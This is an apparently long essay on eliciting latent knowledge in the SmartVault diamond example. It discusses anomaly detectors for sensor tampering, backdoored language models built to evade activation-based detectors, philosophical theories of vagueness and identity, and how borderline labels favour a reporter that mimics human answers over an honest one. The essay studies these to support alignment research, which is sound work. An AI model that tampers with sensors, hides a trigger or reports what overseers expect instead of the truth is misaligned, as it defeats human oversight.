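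Suppose *ε* is 0.1 per cent. The diamond looks undisturbed because nobody touched it in 99.95 per cent of the training cases, because a jeweller cleaned it in 0.04 per cent, and because of an unnoticed swap in 0.01 per cent. "Nobody touched it" is then a plausibly good explanation by itself, so cleaning is as suspicious as a swap. If cleaning made up 5 per cent of the cases, no plausibly good set of explanations could leave it out, and the test would accept cleaning. By the same reasoning, if robots routinely renewed the carbon in everyone's diamonds, gradual replacement would count as normal.

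A finer test could distinguish cleaning from copying without more examples. The jeweller changes why the stone is on the pedestal, but not why it has its shape and flaws, since its bonds held the atoms in place while she carried it. ARC hopes to treat a strawberry picked from a field by a robot the same way, so that it would count as a strawberry even if no robot had picked one before. If the robot smashed the strawberry on the way and then carefully reconstructed it, ARC says it would not count. But ARC adds that, ideally, the reconstructed strawberry should count only if the smashed one would have, and that this is "up to us".

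New ways of protecting the diamond cause more trouble, because the owner bought the SmartVault to stop thieves in ways she couldn't think of herself. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, a clever defence is an unusual reason for it to be safe, so the test might flag the defence as it would tampering. ARC considers this a more severe problem than a few false alarms in ordinary situations.

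It suggests using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest event that explains both readings. If the AI stops the thief, that event is the diamond remaining safe on its plate. If the thief tampers with the camera and the plate separately, it is his earlier plan to deceive the owner. This would allow the owner to accept a clever defence while still catching the tampering.

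With only those two readings, a perfect copy might pass as well, since it looks right on camera and has the right weight. To catch it, the trainers would also have to ask why the stone looks and weighs the same as the one the owner locked up. ARC isn't sure this remedy will work. It says a method that only flagged anything unusual could still be useful, but would not solve ELK.

The rule could also flag every new case, because every case has some rare feature, such as a moth on the camera at 4:17. The explanation "Nobody touched the diamond, and there was no moth on the camera at 4:17" accounts for almost all the training cases but not the new one, so the new case would be suspicious even if nothing had happened to the diamond. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting with a single explanation and only allowing parts of it to be left out, so that nobody can add irrelevant conditions like the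 one about the moth.

### How well detectors work so far

Researchers have tested detectors that use statistical measures in place of the explanations ARC wants. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question came with a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it came with a name like Bob. They fitted detectors to easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob questions among harder ones. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No detector worked for every model and task. On addition, the best detectors scored 1.00 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but on judging a text's sentiment, the average score was only 0.53 for Llama and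 0.49 for Mistral.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. They slightly varied a model's weights many times and measured whether its loss on a new input rose and fell with its loss on trusted examples. Their method scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the same scale for language models with backdoors. The best rival method scored 0.91 on one of these models, which was trained to hide the trigger from detectors that examine internal activations.

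These results are impressive, but ARC itself considers backdoors much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond on camera and a faked one. Keenan and colleagues' method also needs examples in which the trainers know that the model reached its answer in the normal way, and they accept that such examples may be hard to get. In the vault, the trainers would need cases in which they were sure nobody had touched the diamond.

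## Do these cases make ordinary factual claims indeterminate?

An owner who learns that a thief has replaced all the carbon in her stone knows what happened, but she may still wonder whether "The diamond is still in the vault" is true. If the sentence is neither true nor false, perhaps its meaning was never exact enough for anyone to answer her honestly. Nearly all everyday words have borderline cases, so the same worry would apply to "The door is shut" and "The thief has gone".

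The argument behind the worry goes like this:

1. Some cases have no settled answer. After gradual replacement, even someone who knew every physical fact could not tell whether the diamond was still in the vault.
2. If nobody with all the physical facts could tell, then "The diamond is still in the vault" is neither true nor false in that case.
3. A sentence that is neither true nor false in some possible case has no determinate truth conditions.
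4. So "The diamond is still in the vault" has no determinate truth conditions.
5. A sentence with no determinate truth conditions is never determinately true, even when nobody has touched the stone.

If borderline cases made ordinary factual claims indeterminate, narrow elicitation would have nothing to elicit, because it relies on questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened.

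### Unsettled in some cases or in all

A question can seem to have no answer when it does have one. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, we can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that we should never stop inquiring just because a question seems to have no answer. Still, people who disagree about the replaced diamond can agree about where every atom went, and it is hard to imagine what further discovery would settle their disagreement. So it seems reasonable to accept step 1, at least provisionally.

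Theories of vagueness disagree about step 2, but the argument fails even if we grant it, because the argument uses "no determinate truth conditions" in two senses. In steps 3 and 4, the phrase means that the sentence has no truth value in at least one possible situation, such as gradual replacement. To support step 5, it would have to mean that the sentence has no truth value in any situation. The same reasoning would imply that 1/*x* has no value when *x* is 2, because it has none when *x* is 0.

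Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, even though our use of "bald" sets no exact number of hairs to decide the cases in between. The commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* who called the rebuilt diamond ambiguous would likewise accept that clearer cases have true answers.

So anyone who wants to reach step 5 has to find something unsettled about the diamond when nobody has touched it. There are arguments for that too, but their strength depends on what it means for a case to be unsettled.

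### A sharp boundary nobody can know

Epistemicists reject step 2. They think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance and that every borderline sentence is either true or false. On their view, if gradual replacement destroys the owner's diamond at all, one particular replacement destroys it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in 1994, explains our ignorance with the idea of a margin for error. Let *S(n)* mean that the stone is still hers after *n* replacements, and let *m* be the last number for which this is true. Nobody can distinguish *n* replacements from *n* + 1 well enough to judge the two cases differently, so a person can know *S(n)* only if *S(n + 1)* is also true. Otherwise, the person would be right only by luck. But *S(m + 1)* is false, so nobody can know *S(m)*, even though it is true.

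Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, which makes it as unpredictable as the weather in the distant future. Many philosophers accept that words could have such boundaries but think it would be a miracle if they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field thinks nobody rational could be afraid of having only just become old. It would be just as odd for the diamond's owner to worry that the next atom to change will be the one that makes the diamond cease to exist.

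Epistemicists reply with an argument about betting. Suppose the owner is sure that the stone was hers at the start and is not hers after 10²² replacements. If she bets against each replacement being the fatal one, she must lose one of the bets. Her probabilities that each replacement is fatal must therefore add up to 1, and as with the lottery tickets, they can't all be zero. But epistemicists assume here that one of the replacements was fatal. Someone who doubts this will say that nobody could settle the bets.

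If the epistemicists are right, the owner's sentence has complete truth conditions, and a borderline case is an extreme kind of hidden case. It has an answer, but even someone who had followed every atom could not know it.

### Degrees of truth

Another approach gives sentences truth values between 0, for completely false, and 1, for completely true. Suppose the value of *S(n)* falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 10²² replacements. On one common rule, the sentence "If the stone is hers after *n* replacements, it is hers after *n* + 1" has a value of 1 − 10⁻²². This explains why people accept every step of the reasoning but reject the conclusion, since 10²² tiny errors add up to a large one.

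A degree of truth differs from a probability. After the thief's trick with the bag, the probability that the owner's stone is in the vault is 0.5, but the truth value of "Her stone is in the vault" is either 1 or 0.

Degree theories have trouble with compound sentences. They usually give an "or" sentence the value of its truer half and an "and" sentence the value of its less true half. Suppose the robber has rebuilt a stone from the old carbon, and "The stone on the pedestal is hers" and "The robber's stone is hers" each have a value of 0.5. Then "One or the other is hers" has a value of only 0.5, although most people would think it clearly true. "The stone on the pedestal is hers and it isn't" also has a value of 0.5, which is high for a contradiction.

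These theories also don't get rid of sharp lines. The sentence stops being completely true at one exact replacement, and its value drops below 0.323 at another. Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can reply that a polygon models a circle better the more sides it has, even though a circle has no straight sides. That is a fair defence of degrees as a model, but it doesn't show that the owner's sentence really has a truth value with nine decimal places.

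### Three ways to make the sentence exact

Supervaluationists accept step 2. Kit Fine, who developed the theory for vague language in 1975, treated a vague word as one that speakers could make exact in many admissible ways, called precisifications. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, calls a sentence super-true if it is true however we settle the meanings we have left unsettled, and super-false if it is false however we settle them. A sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others has no truth value.

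The owner's sentence has at least three candidate precisifications:

- **Continuous form.** A single solid diamond has stayed in the vault without interruption since she locked it up.
- **Same matter.** The vault contains a diamond made of at least 99 per cent of the original carbon nuclei.
- **Exact likeness.** The vault contains a diamond with the same kinds of atom in the same arrangement as the original.

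| What happened | Continuous form | Same matter | Exact likeness | Verdict using all three | Verdict without exact likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the stone | True | True | True | True | True |
| A thief left a glass fake | False | False | False | False | False |
| A thief replaced its atoms one by one | True | False | True | Neither | Neither |
| A thief took it apart and rebuilt it | False | True | True | Neither | Neither |
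| A thief left a perfect copy | False | False | True | Neither | False |
| A thief buried idle machines in it | True | True | False | Neither | True |

If all three precisifications must agree, only the untouched stone and the glass fake get a definite answer. Even when a thief takes the owner's diamond home and leaves a perfect copy, the claim that the diamond is still in the vault is neither true nor false. If we drop exact likeness as a precisification, the copy is not her diamond and the stone with the machines is. Gradual replacement and rebuilding remain unsettled, as we would expect if people care about both continuous form and sameness of matter, and the two sometimes conflict.

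Supervaluationists have a reason to drop exact likeness as a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, a precisification is admissible only if it preserves the truth value of every sentence that is already determinately true or false. It is determinately true that the owner can scratch her diamond without losing it, and exact likeness would make that false. It would also make two stones hers whenever a thief built a good enough copy. An owner who only wanted a diamond exactly like her old one could use that standard, but she would no longer be asking whether her diamond is still in the vault.

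A precisification must also treat related borderline cases consistently. If a stone with 60 per cent of its original carbon counts as hers, a similar stone with 70 per cent must count too. Respecting these connections is supervaluationism's main advantage over degrees of truth. Suppose the robber has rebuilt a stone from the old carbon. The stone on the pedestal is hers if we go by continuous form, and the robber's stone is hers if we go by matter. "Exactly one of these stones is hers" is therefore super-true, even though it isn't super-true of either stone that it is hers. Lewis admits this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse.

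Critics object more to a similar claim about boundaries. If a thief only removes atoms, then on every precisification the diamond ceases to exist at one particular removal. So it is super-true that a single removal ended it. Supervaluationists usually add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold, which can sound like taking back what they just asserted.

The theory also conflicts with a natural principle about truth, that "The stone is hers" is true if and only if the stone is hers. In a borderline case, supervaluationists still accept that either the stone is hers or it isn't, because that holds on every precisification. The principle then implies that either "The stone is hers" or "The stone is not hers" is true, so the claim has a truth value after all. To keep the truth-value gap, supervaluationists have to give up the principle or deny that being true is the same as being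 super-true.

One could also read the table by the opposite rule: a sentence is true if at least one precisification makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. After gradual replacement, "The diamond is still there" would then be both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this subvaluationism and notes that, formally, there seems to be no more reason to prefer gaps than overlaps. Both rules give the ordinary verdicts for the untouched stone and the glass fake.

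### Evans's argument against vague identity

Supervaluationists usually attribute vagueness to language, but some philosophers think the world itself is vague. On their view, it could be unsettled whether the stone on the pedestal is the one she locked up, even if all our words were perfectly exact.

Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, tried to show in a single page that this idea is incoherent. Let *a* be the stone the owner locked up and *b* the stone on the pedestal after gradual replacement. Write ∇ for "it is indeterminate whether". Applied to the vault, his argument is:

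1. ∇(*a* = *b*). This is the assumption that Evans wants to refute.
2. So *b* has the property of being a thing such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *a* = *a*.
4. So *a* does not have the property that *b* has.
5. By Leibniz's Law, *a* and *b* are not identical.

Evans took the last line to contradict the first. Barz (2016) explains in *A Note on a Remark of Evans* that the argument is incomplete, and that Evans knew it. The last line, "They are not identical", does not explicitly deny that it is indeterminate whether they are identical. Evans therefore added that, if "definitely" obeys strong enough logical rules, we can put it in front of each earlier line. The conclusion then becomes "Definitely, *a* and *b* are not identical", which is inconsistent with the first line. Barz thinks a different repair is more promising.

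Some identity statements are plainly indeterminate because of their wording, and the argument does not rule these out, though it can seem to. Suppose the owner leaves her "finest" diamond to a niece. The owner has a larger round stone and a purer square one, and nothing settles whether she meant size or purity. It is then indeterminate whether her finest diamond is the round stone. But no stone has the odd property in line 2, since the round stone is definitely the round stone and the square one definitely isn't. The indeterminacy comes entirely from the word "finest", so line 2 does not follow from line 1.

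Lewis replied in 1988 to critics who thought Evans had overlooked examples like this. A University of Manchester summary of Lewis's letters explains that he thought the argument was meant to support the view that vagueness is a matter of language. Lewis reports that Evans confirmed this reading. Someone who holds that view can say that "the stone she locked up" is imprecise, and so accept line 1 without accepting what the argument infers from it. This reply isn't available to someone who thinks the vagueness is in the stones, because on their view the stones' names are supposed to pick them out exactly.

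Defenders of vague objects can answer Evans' argument in several ways. Priest, in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, thinks it obvious that Mount Everest has no precise boundaries, and concludes that the argument must be flawed. The flaw may be in the final step, which uses Leibniz's Law. If *a* and *b* differ in some property, the law implies that "*a* = *b*" is not true, but someone who allows truth-value gaps can say that the sentence isn't false either.

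Williams (2008), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, proposes that vagueness in the world could make it indeterminate what a name refers to. A defender of vague objects could then reject line 2 for much the same reason as Lewis. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* reaches the stronger conclusion that the defender could object to every step. Lewis didn't expect logic to change anyone's mind on this. He argued in his letters that anyone can escape refutation, so we can only compare the advantages and disadvantages of each theory.

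Positing vagueness in the world seems to help little in the vault case. We can describe where the thief put every carbon nucleus without mentioning "the same diamond", and the doubt arises only when we try to apply those words. Merricks objects that if a sentence lacks a truth value because no fact makes it true, then what is missing seems to be in the world. But what is missing could also be a decision about how to use the word "same", which further physical facts about the carbon would not provide.

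### Which atoms are the diamond?

Unger's problem of the many is a better way to reach step 5, because it applies to a stone that nobody has touched. Lewis introduces it with a cloud, which thins out so gradually at the edges that many collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. A diamond's edge is much sharper, but not perfectly sharp, because hydrogen and oxygen atoms bond to its outermost carbon, and a carbon atom at a damaged corner may be only loosely attached.

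Suppose just 100 atoms are doubtful in this way. We can include or exclude each of them, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, slightly different collections of atoms. Every one of them weighs about 0.2 grams and sparkles on the pedestal. If they are all diamonds, the owner has about 10³⁰ diamonds. If only one is, something must make it a diamond when the others are not, and nothing seems to. If none is, the vault never contained a diamond.

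This shows that exactly which atoms are part of the diamond is unsettled in every situation, but the owner didn't ask about that. On each precisification, the collection of atoms that is the diamond lies on the pedestal, well inside the walls. So "The diamond is in the vault" is super-true, while "This hydrogen atom is part of the diamond" has no truth value. Similarly, in Lewis's example, we can truly say that a famous architect designed Fred's house even if we have never decided whether "house" includes the attached garage, provided that the architect designed both.

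Epistemicists reach the same answer more directly, since they think that exactly one collection is the diamond and that we cannot know which. Lewis also suggests counting all the collections as diamonds but treating them as one for everyday purposes, because they overlap almost completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) explains that he took this to be an ordinary way of counting. A man who finds walking difficult and asks how many roads he must cross will want to hear "one" if two roads have merged at that point. Counting this way works for the diamond's surface but not for Fred's house, which is much smaller without the garage.

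In *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, McKinnon (2002) argues that supervaluations don't solve the problem, and that his reasons also count against the epistemicist solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an objection to him and Thomas Sattig that if something is a mountain, there should be facts that make it one and that make its near neighbours not mountains. A precisification that simply picks one of 10³⁰ collections of atoms doesn't seem to provide any such fact about the diamond.

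*Vague Objects* raises a different difficulty: if we have never decided which object a name refers to, we may not be able to have beliefs about that very object. But the owner surely has beliefs about her own diamond. *Vague Objects* therefore prefers to say that there is one diamond with a vague boundary. Lewis doubts that this helps, because the precise collections would still be there alongside the vague diamond, and they look and behave too much like diamonds for us to deny that they are diamonds.

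These are good objections to particular explanations of why there is one diamond on the pedestal, but much weaker objections to the claim that there is one. Even Lewis's opponents mostly start by assuming that we should be able to say there is one diamond.

### Where the borderline cases begin

If one particular replacement first made it unclear whether the stone was hers, that would be another implausibly sharp line, like the one we were trying to avoid. It seems more likely that some cases are borderline cases of being borderline, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Twilight is the usual example, since we are as unsure when it begins as we are when day ends.

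For supervaluationists, this means that "admissible precisification" is itself vague. I set the threshold for "the same matter" at 99 per cent of the original carbon. A threshold of 98 per cent would probably be admissible too, but it is hard to say whether 60 per cent would be. Lewis accepts that the range of intended interpretations depends on context and is somewhat indeterminate. If we added a category for cases where it is unclear whether they are borderline, the same difficulty would arise at the edge of that category.

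People's judgments don't settle where the edge is, because they can shift with the order of the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Raffman predicted that someone judging a series of colours from blue to green, and then back again, would keep saying "green" for a while on the way back, even for shades she had just called blue. Raffman and two psychologists confirmed such an effect experimentally. If identity works similarly, an inspector reading ten years of reports on the diamond in order might start denying that it was the same stone at year seven, then read backwards and keep denying it until she reached year five.

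Higher-order vagueness also casts doubt on the logical rules Evans uses in his argument, which imply that whatever is indeterminate is definitely indeterminate. But the argument still applies to any identity that is definitely indeterminate, and a defender of vague objects would presumably want to offer at least one clear example.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. One reason to doubt that it exists is that people don't ordinarily talk about "borderline borderline" cases. That isn't strong evidence, since people also avoid saying "I know that I know that I know", which is confusing but meaningful.

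In 2020 Fine gave up the idea that particular cases are borderline in themselves. He now thinks we must suspend judgment somewhere in a series that runs from clear cases of a word to clear non-cases, but that no specific case requires it. The encyclopedia compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which can move but never leaves the tube. So an inspector who had to judge the diamond for every day of the ten years would have to suspend judgment on some days, but she might answer confidently about any one day if asked about it alone.

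This fits gradual replacement quite well. It fits the robber's rebuilt stone less well, because the difficulty there comes from two standards that give opposite answers, and there need not be a series. The encyclopedia raises the same doubt with the example of a two-headed man who loses one head, where it is unclear whether he has been decapitated. Williamson also objects that Fine's new logic rules out even more innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic does, an established alternative that already gives up some standard forms of proof.

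Using higher-order vagueness to argue for step 5 repeats the sorites, with "unclear" in place of "diamond". The argument is that if the unclear cases have no sharp edge, then a stone with one replacement fewer than an unclear case must also be unclear, and so on back to the untouched stone. Anyone who rejected the sorites when it seemed to prove that a single carbon atom was a diamond has the same reason to reject it here.

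## Must every case have a correct answer?

"The diamond is still in the vault" can be true when nobody has touched the stone, even if it is neither true nor false when a thief has rebuilt it. Training a reporter might still require a correct answer in every case, since guaranteeing that the reporter is never wrong seems to require correct answers to compare its reports with. Flint and his co-authors built an argument on that requirement in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, published in February 2022. They suppose that somebody has solved ELK and ask whether anything absurd follows.

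An ontology is a way of sorting things into kinds. LessWrong's *Ontology* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can easily talk about chairs because they count very nearly the same things as chairs. Ontology identification means finding a human concept like this inside a predictor that may sort the world quite differently. Flint and his co-authors consider a method that would do this automatically from only a limited set of cases that people have labelled.

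### Two guarantees

A case is a starting situation for the vault together with a plan. Let *C* be the set of cases under consideration. The argument assumes the owner's question is objective, meaning it has a yes-or-no answer in every case in *C*. The trainers may choose *C* to make this true. For example, they could leave out cases where the plan grinds the diamond to dust, or splits it and keeps both halves in the vault.

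Some of these cases form the easy set, *E*. People can answer every case in *E* perfectly, and they can also recognise which cases belong to it. In the SmartVault, *E* might contain the plans that use only one actuator. The method receives some correctly labelled cases from *E*, along with a predictor, and must find a reporter that meets two guarantees:

- **Safety.** The reporter is conservative, which means that it says yes only when the true answer is yes. It may wrongly say no.
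- **Generalization.** The reporter is helpful, which means that it says yes in at least one case outside *E*.

A reporter could meet the conservative guarantee by always answering no, or the helpful one by always answering yes. Meeting both is hard because the reporter must then be right about a case that nobody labelled.

The method has to find a reporter only if the predictor does "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's intermediate calculations would be both conservative and helpful. Flint and his co-authors don't define "simple".

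### From two labels to every case

Six cases are enough to show how the argument works:

| Case | What the plan does | Is her diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One actuator bolts the door, and nobody comes | Yes |
| 2 | One actuator opens the door, and a thief walks out with the diamond | No |
| 3 | Two actuators trap a thief | Yes |
| 4 | Hundreds of actuators stop a thief in a way no human can follow | Yes |
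| 5 | Hundreds of actuators fake the video while a thief takes the diamond | No |
| 6 | Hundreds of actuators take the diamond apart and rebuild it | Unsettled |

Suppose people label cases 1 and 2, and the method finds a reporter that answers yes to cases 1 and 3. Because the reporter is conservative, its answer to case 3 must be right, and the trainers can add case 3 to the easy set as if a person had checked it. They then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and look for a reporter that is helpful relative to cases 1, 2 and 3. The new reporter answers yes to case 4, so they add that case to the easy set too.

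The trainers keep all these reporters and take the answer to be yes if any of them says yes. If *Bₖ* is the set of cases that have received a yes after *k* rounds, and *R* is the set to which the next reporter says yes, then *Bₖ*₊₁ = *Bₖ* ∪ *R*. The combined reporter is still conservative, because none of its members gives a wrong yes. If the trainers can always find another suitable predictor while any true yes remains outside *Bₖ*, the process cannot stop until every true yes has been found. The combined reporter then answers every case in *C* correctly, since the remaining cases are all true noes.

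This has a strange consequence for Case 6. If the case belongs to *C*, it has a correct answer by assumption. If that answer is yes, some later reporter must give it, and if it is no, the finished reporter's no will be right. Either way, two labels about an ordinary door, combined with predictors, would have been enough to settle whether a diamond survives being taken apart.

Flint and his co-authors find this unreasonable because of how people extend their concepts. One of them was at a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals. If people extend "diamond" in the same way, a method that extended the concept for them would need to know what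 they value. But the labels answered only factual questions, so Flint and his co-authors ask where the information about values came from.

They aren't satisfied by having the method stop before it reaches strange cases. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so knowing when to stop would also require knowing those goals. Flint meant the mirrored dog to show the same thing.

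A commenter replied that the labels do teach something about values. Suppose every pilot in the training data is either both licensed and experienced or neither. A system could detect that the foreign pilot has only one of the two features, and decline to judge. It would still need some way to tell which features matter. Otherwise, if the unlicensed pilots happened to be named John, Sarah and Kelly, it might learn to classify pilots by name.

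This seems a good answer to the question about stopping. The system only needs to detect that two natural readings of the organisers' labels disagree, not predict what the organisers would decide. The labels for cases 1 and 2 likewise fit both "the same carbon" and "the same uninterrupted solid body", which give opposite answers in case 6.

### "Ambiguous" as an answer

Another commenter asked why the true function has to be total. A total function gives an answer for every case in *C*, while a partial function may give no answer for some. In the example, a partial function would give yes for cases 1, 3 and 4, no for cases 2 and 5, and no answer for case 6.

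The commenter proposed a reporter that recognises the easy cases, solves some hard cases that have clear answers, and labels the rest "ambiguous", including a diamond that someone has taken apart and rebuilt. A planner looking for a yes could then choose the plan in case 3 or case 4 without having to decide case 6. Similarly, we could aim for a world in which we are sure nobody is burning in a volcano, even if we can't say of every possible arrangement of molecules whether it is a person.

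Flint had argued that anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny the true boundary, the generalization or the safety guarantee. He took denying the boundary to mean that there is "just no fact of the matter" about the question, and he asked how the reporter's answers could then be guaranteed to be safe.

That is a strong reply to someone who thinks the question never has a correct answer, but the commenter claims only that it sometimes lacks one. A safety guarantee can still be defined using a partial function. Let *D* be the set of cases that have a correct answer, and let *f(c)* be that answer for each case *c* in *D*. The guarantee is then that whenever the reporter answers yes to *c*, *c* is in *D* and *f(c)* is yes. A reporter that said yes to the theft in case 5 would violate both this guarantee and the original.

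*Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a conservative reporter both as one that never answers yes when the true answer is no, and as one whose yes is always true. These descriptions are equivalent if every case has a correct answer, but they differ over case 6, the rebuilt diamond. A reporter that answered yes there would meet the first description but not the second, because neither yes nor no is true. Trainers should require every yes to be true. If they ruled out only false answers, they could end up using a yes in case 6 as a label, and later reporters would learn from it that rebuilding a diamond is harmless.

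With that change, repeated rounds can at most find all the cases that are clearly yes. This may be close to what Flint and his co-authors first described, since they let the trainers restrict *C* to cases with objective answers. Another commenter complained that the meaning of *C* drifts during the argument. At the start it excludes a diamond ground to dust, but by the end it seems to include cases where the question's meaning depends on what people value. I think this complaint is right, and it removes much of the absurdity. If a set has no borderline cases, a method can answer everything in it without extending anyone's concept of a diamond to such cases.

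Flint could still ask how the reporter is supposed to recognise the edge of *D*. The commenter who suggested "ambiguous" admitted they might have no test for which cases are ambiguous, and higher-order vagueness makes it unlikely that *D* has a sharp edge.

But a reporter can stay inside *D* without finding its edge by answering yes only in the clearest cases. It would meet the safety guarantee even if it answered "ambiguous" in many cases that have clear answers. It would have to identify every yes case only if the process never ran out of suitable predictors, which is an assumption separate from safety.

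The drawback of this caution is that the commenter's "ambiguous" covers both questions with no settled answer and questions that the reporter has failed to answer. If the reporter says "ambiguous" about case 5, a planner would reject the plan, which is all the owner needs if she is only choosing what the vault should do. But if she wants to know what happened, she might mistake the case for a puzzle about identity when in fact a thief has her diamond. "I can't tell" would be a more honest answer.

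### Learning from its own answers

Several commenters objected that repeated rounds cannot create information. One pointed out that nobody can be completely certain of a yes, so suppose the reporter is 99 per cent sure. If the trainers record the new label as 99 per cent certain, they only restate what the original data already implied, but if they treat it as certain, errors build up. If each label has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 new labels are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for 500 labels it is less than 1 per cent.

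Flint suggested training several reporters and accepting a yes only if they all agree. Two reporters that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent. He hoped to make the errors independent by using different sensors, such as cameras and microphones.

A commenter answered with an example in which agreement doesn't help. The cases are numbers from 0 to 1, and the true answer is yes up to 0.5. Any number of reporters could all wrongly answer yes between 0.50 and 0.51. Each reporter, and the group as a whole, would be wrong on 1 per cent of the range. Reporters for the vault could easily share an error too. A reporter using a camera and another using a microphone might make different mistakes about where the thief is, but if both learned the word "diamond" from the same labels, they could well make the same mistake about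 the rebuilt stone.

Another commenter put the objection in terms of probability. Let *H* be the claim that the diamond is in the vault, and *e* the reporter's latest answer. For an ideal reasoner,

*P(H)* = *P(e)P(H* | *e)* + *P*(not *e*)*P(H* | not *e)*.

If the reasoner can already work out *e* from the data, *P(e)* is 1 and the second term disappears. Then *P(H* | *e)* = *P(H)*, so hearing the answer doesn't change the probability of *H*.

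Flint accepts this. He says the same intuition led him and his co-authors to write about the process, and that they never intended it as a way of solving ELK. But he doesn't think it settles the matter. The rounds might be steps in one long calculation, like the steps of a proof, which add nothing to the axioms but can still lead to a surprising theorem. If so, what matters is how much the original data imply.

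The answer seems to depend on the kind of case. Each round can use new sensors, which supply new evidence about where the thief went and what he carried. That evidence could help with the hidden theft in case 5. But the only thing missing in case 6 is how the owner uses the word "same", and more sensors won't show the trainers that.

One commenter suggested proving this by describing two situations with the same labels and background information but different correct answers in some new case. A conservative reporter could not answer yes in that case, because yes would be wrong in one of the situations. In the vault example, one owner might count a rebuilt diamond as hers and another might not, even though both label cases 1 and 2 the same way.

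Flint objected that this would also show that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs from labelled photographs, since the labels might always have meant something else. He is right that the argument proves too much if any imaginable meaning counts. An owner who says "the diamond is there" could conceivably mean only that it appears on camera. But learning normally relies on assumptions about what people are likely to mean, and reasonable assumptions would exclude that reading. Excluding either owner's view of the rebuilt diamond would be much harder, because people divided so evenly over the rebuilt boat.

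### Where the process might stop

The guarantee of one new yes in each round is also weaker than it looks, because the new case can differ trivially from the old ones. A commenter illustrated this with an example from the original write-up, a system that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. Its easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. In each round the system learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it can judge an essay that was previously too long. It improves forever without learning to judge any difficult essay. A reporter for the vault could likewise accept an untouched diamond on a video one day longer each round, and never learn to judge a plan with two actuators.

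Flint agreed and suggested requiring each round to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10 per cent, only about 0.5 per cent would be left after 50 rounds (0.9⁵⁰). As he says, this is a much stronger guarantee. It would also help with another commenter's worry that the process would take too long. A vault with 500 on-off actuators has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, possible settings, far too many to add one by one. Flint had replied that even an impossibly slow process would show that the extension was possible in principle.

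The process could also run out of suitable predictors. Flint and his co-authors think it would be "rather surprising" if, at some point, no prediction task could open up even one more case. Two commenters saw the assumption that such a task always exists as the weak point. One argued that it becomes a stronger claim as *C* grows, so anyone who includes cases with a contested meaning should already doubt it. The other thought that a solution to ELK didn't need it. The commenter who discussed the mirrored dog with Flint also expected the process to settle on something smaller than *C*.

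Flint thinks that denying there is always another case to solve amounts to saying that automated ontology identification, as he defines it, is impossible. But his definition requires the method to work only when a predictor does useful computation. If the trainers reached a point where no predictor did, the process would stop without the method having failed. They would have a reporter that could recognise many thefts but gave no answer about rebuilt diamonds, which would be enough for ARC's narrow elicitation.

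Flint and his co-authors set out to find an impossibility theorem, but report that they found neither a theorem nor a formal inconsistency. They also say that either half of their argument could easily be mistaken. They considered using David Wolpert's result that a device inside a deterministic universe cannot infer the opposite of its own output. But this would rule out only self-referential questions, and the owner's question about her diamond isn't one.

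A theorem would rule out extending a human word mechanically from a finite set of familiar cases to cases people don't yet understand. People might still be able to understand the predictor. The owner could study its physics piece by piece, learn what the vault would do to her stone in case 6, and decide for herself whether to keep calling it her diamond.

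## Training a reporter when some questions have no settled answer

The owner can decide whether to call one rebuilt stone her diamond. But training a reporter takes thousands of labels, and the labellers may have only "yes" and "no" to choose from. If some training cases are borderline, the labellers have to pick an answer when neither is clearly right, which can push training towards the human simulator.

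### A hundred forced labels

Suppose the trainers collect 10,000 labels from people who know exactly what happened in each case. In 9,900 cases the answer is clear, and both the direct translator and the human simulator match the label. In the other 100, a thief has rebuilt the diamond or replaced about half of its carbon. The direct translator still has to answer "yes" or "no", and its answer differs from the label in 50 of these cases, which gives it an error rate of 0.5 per cent across all 10,000. The human simulator predicts what the labeller will write, so its error rate is zero.

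Training still favours the human simulator, even though nobody has made a mistake about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a model learns to predict human answers, anything arbitrary in those answers acts like an error in the data. They think that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training might tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000, so fifty disagreements among those examples would be at least fifty times too many.

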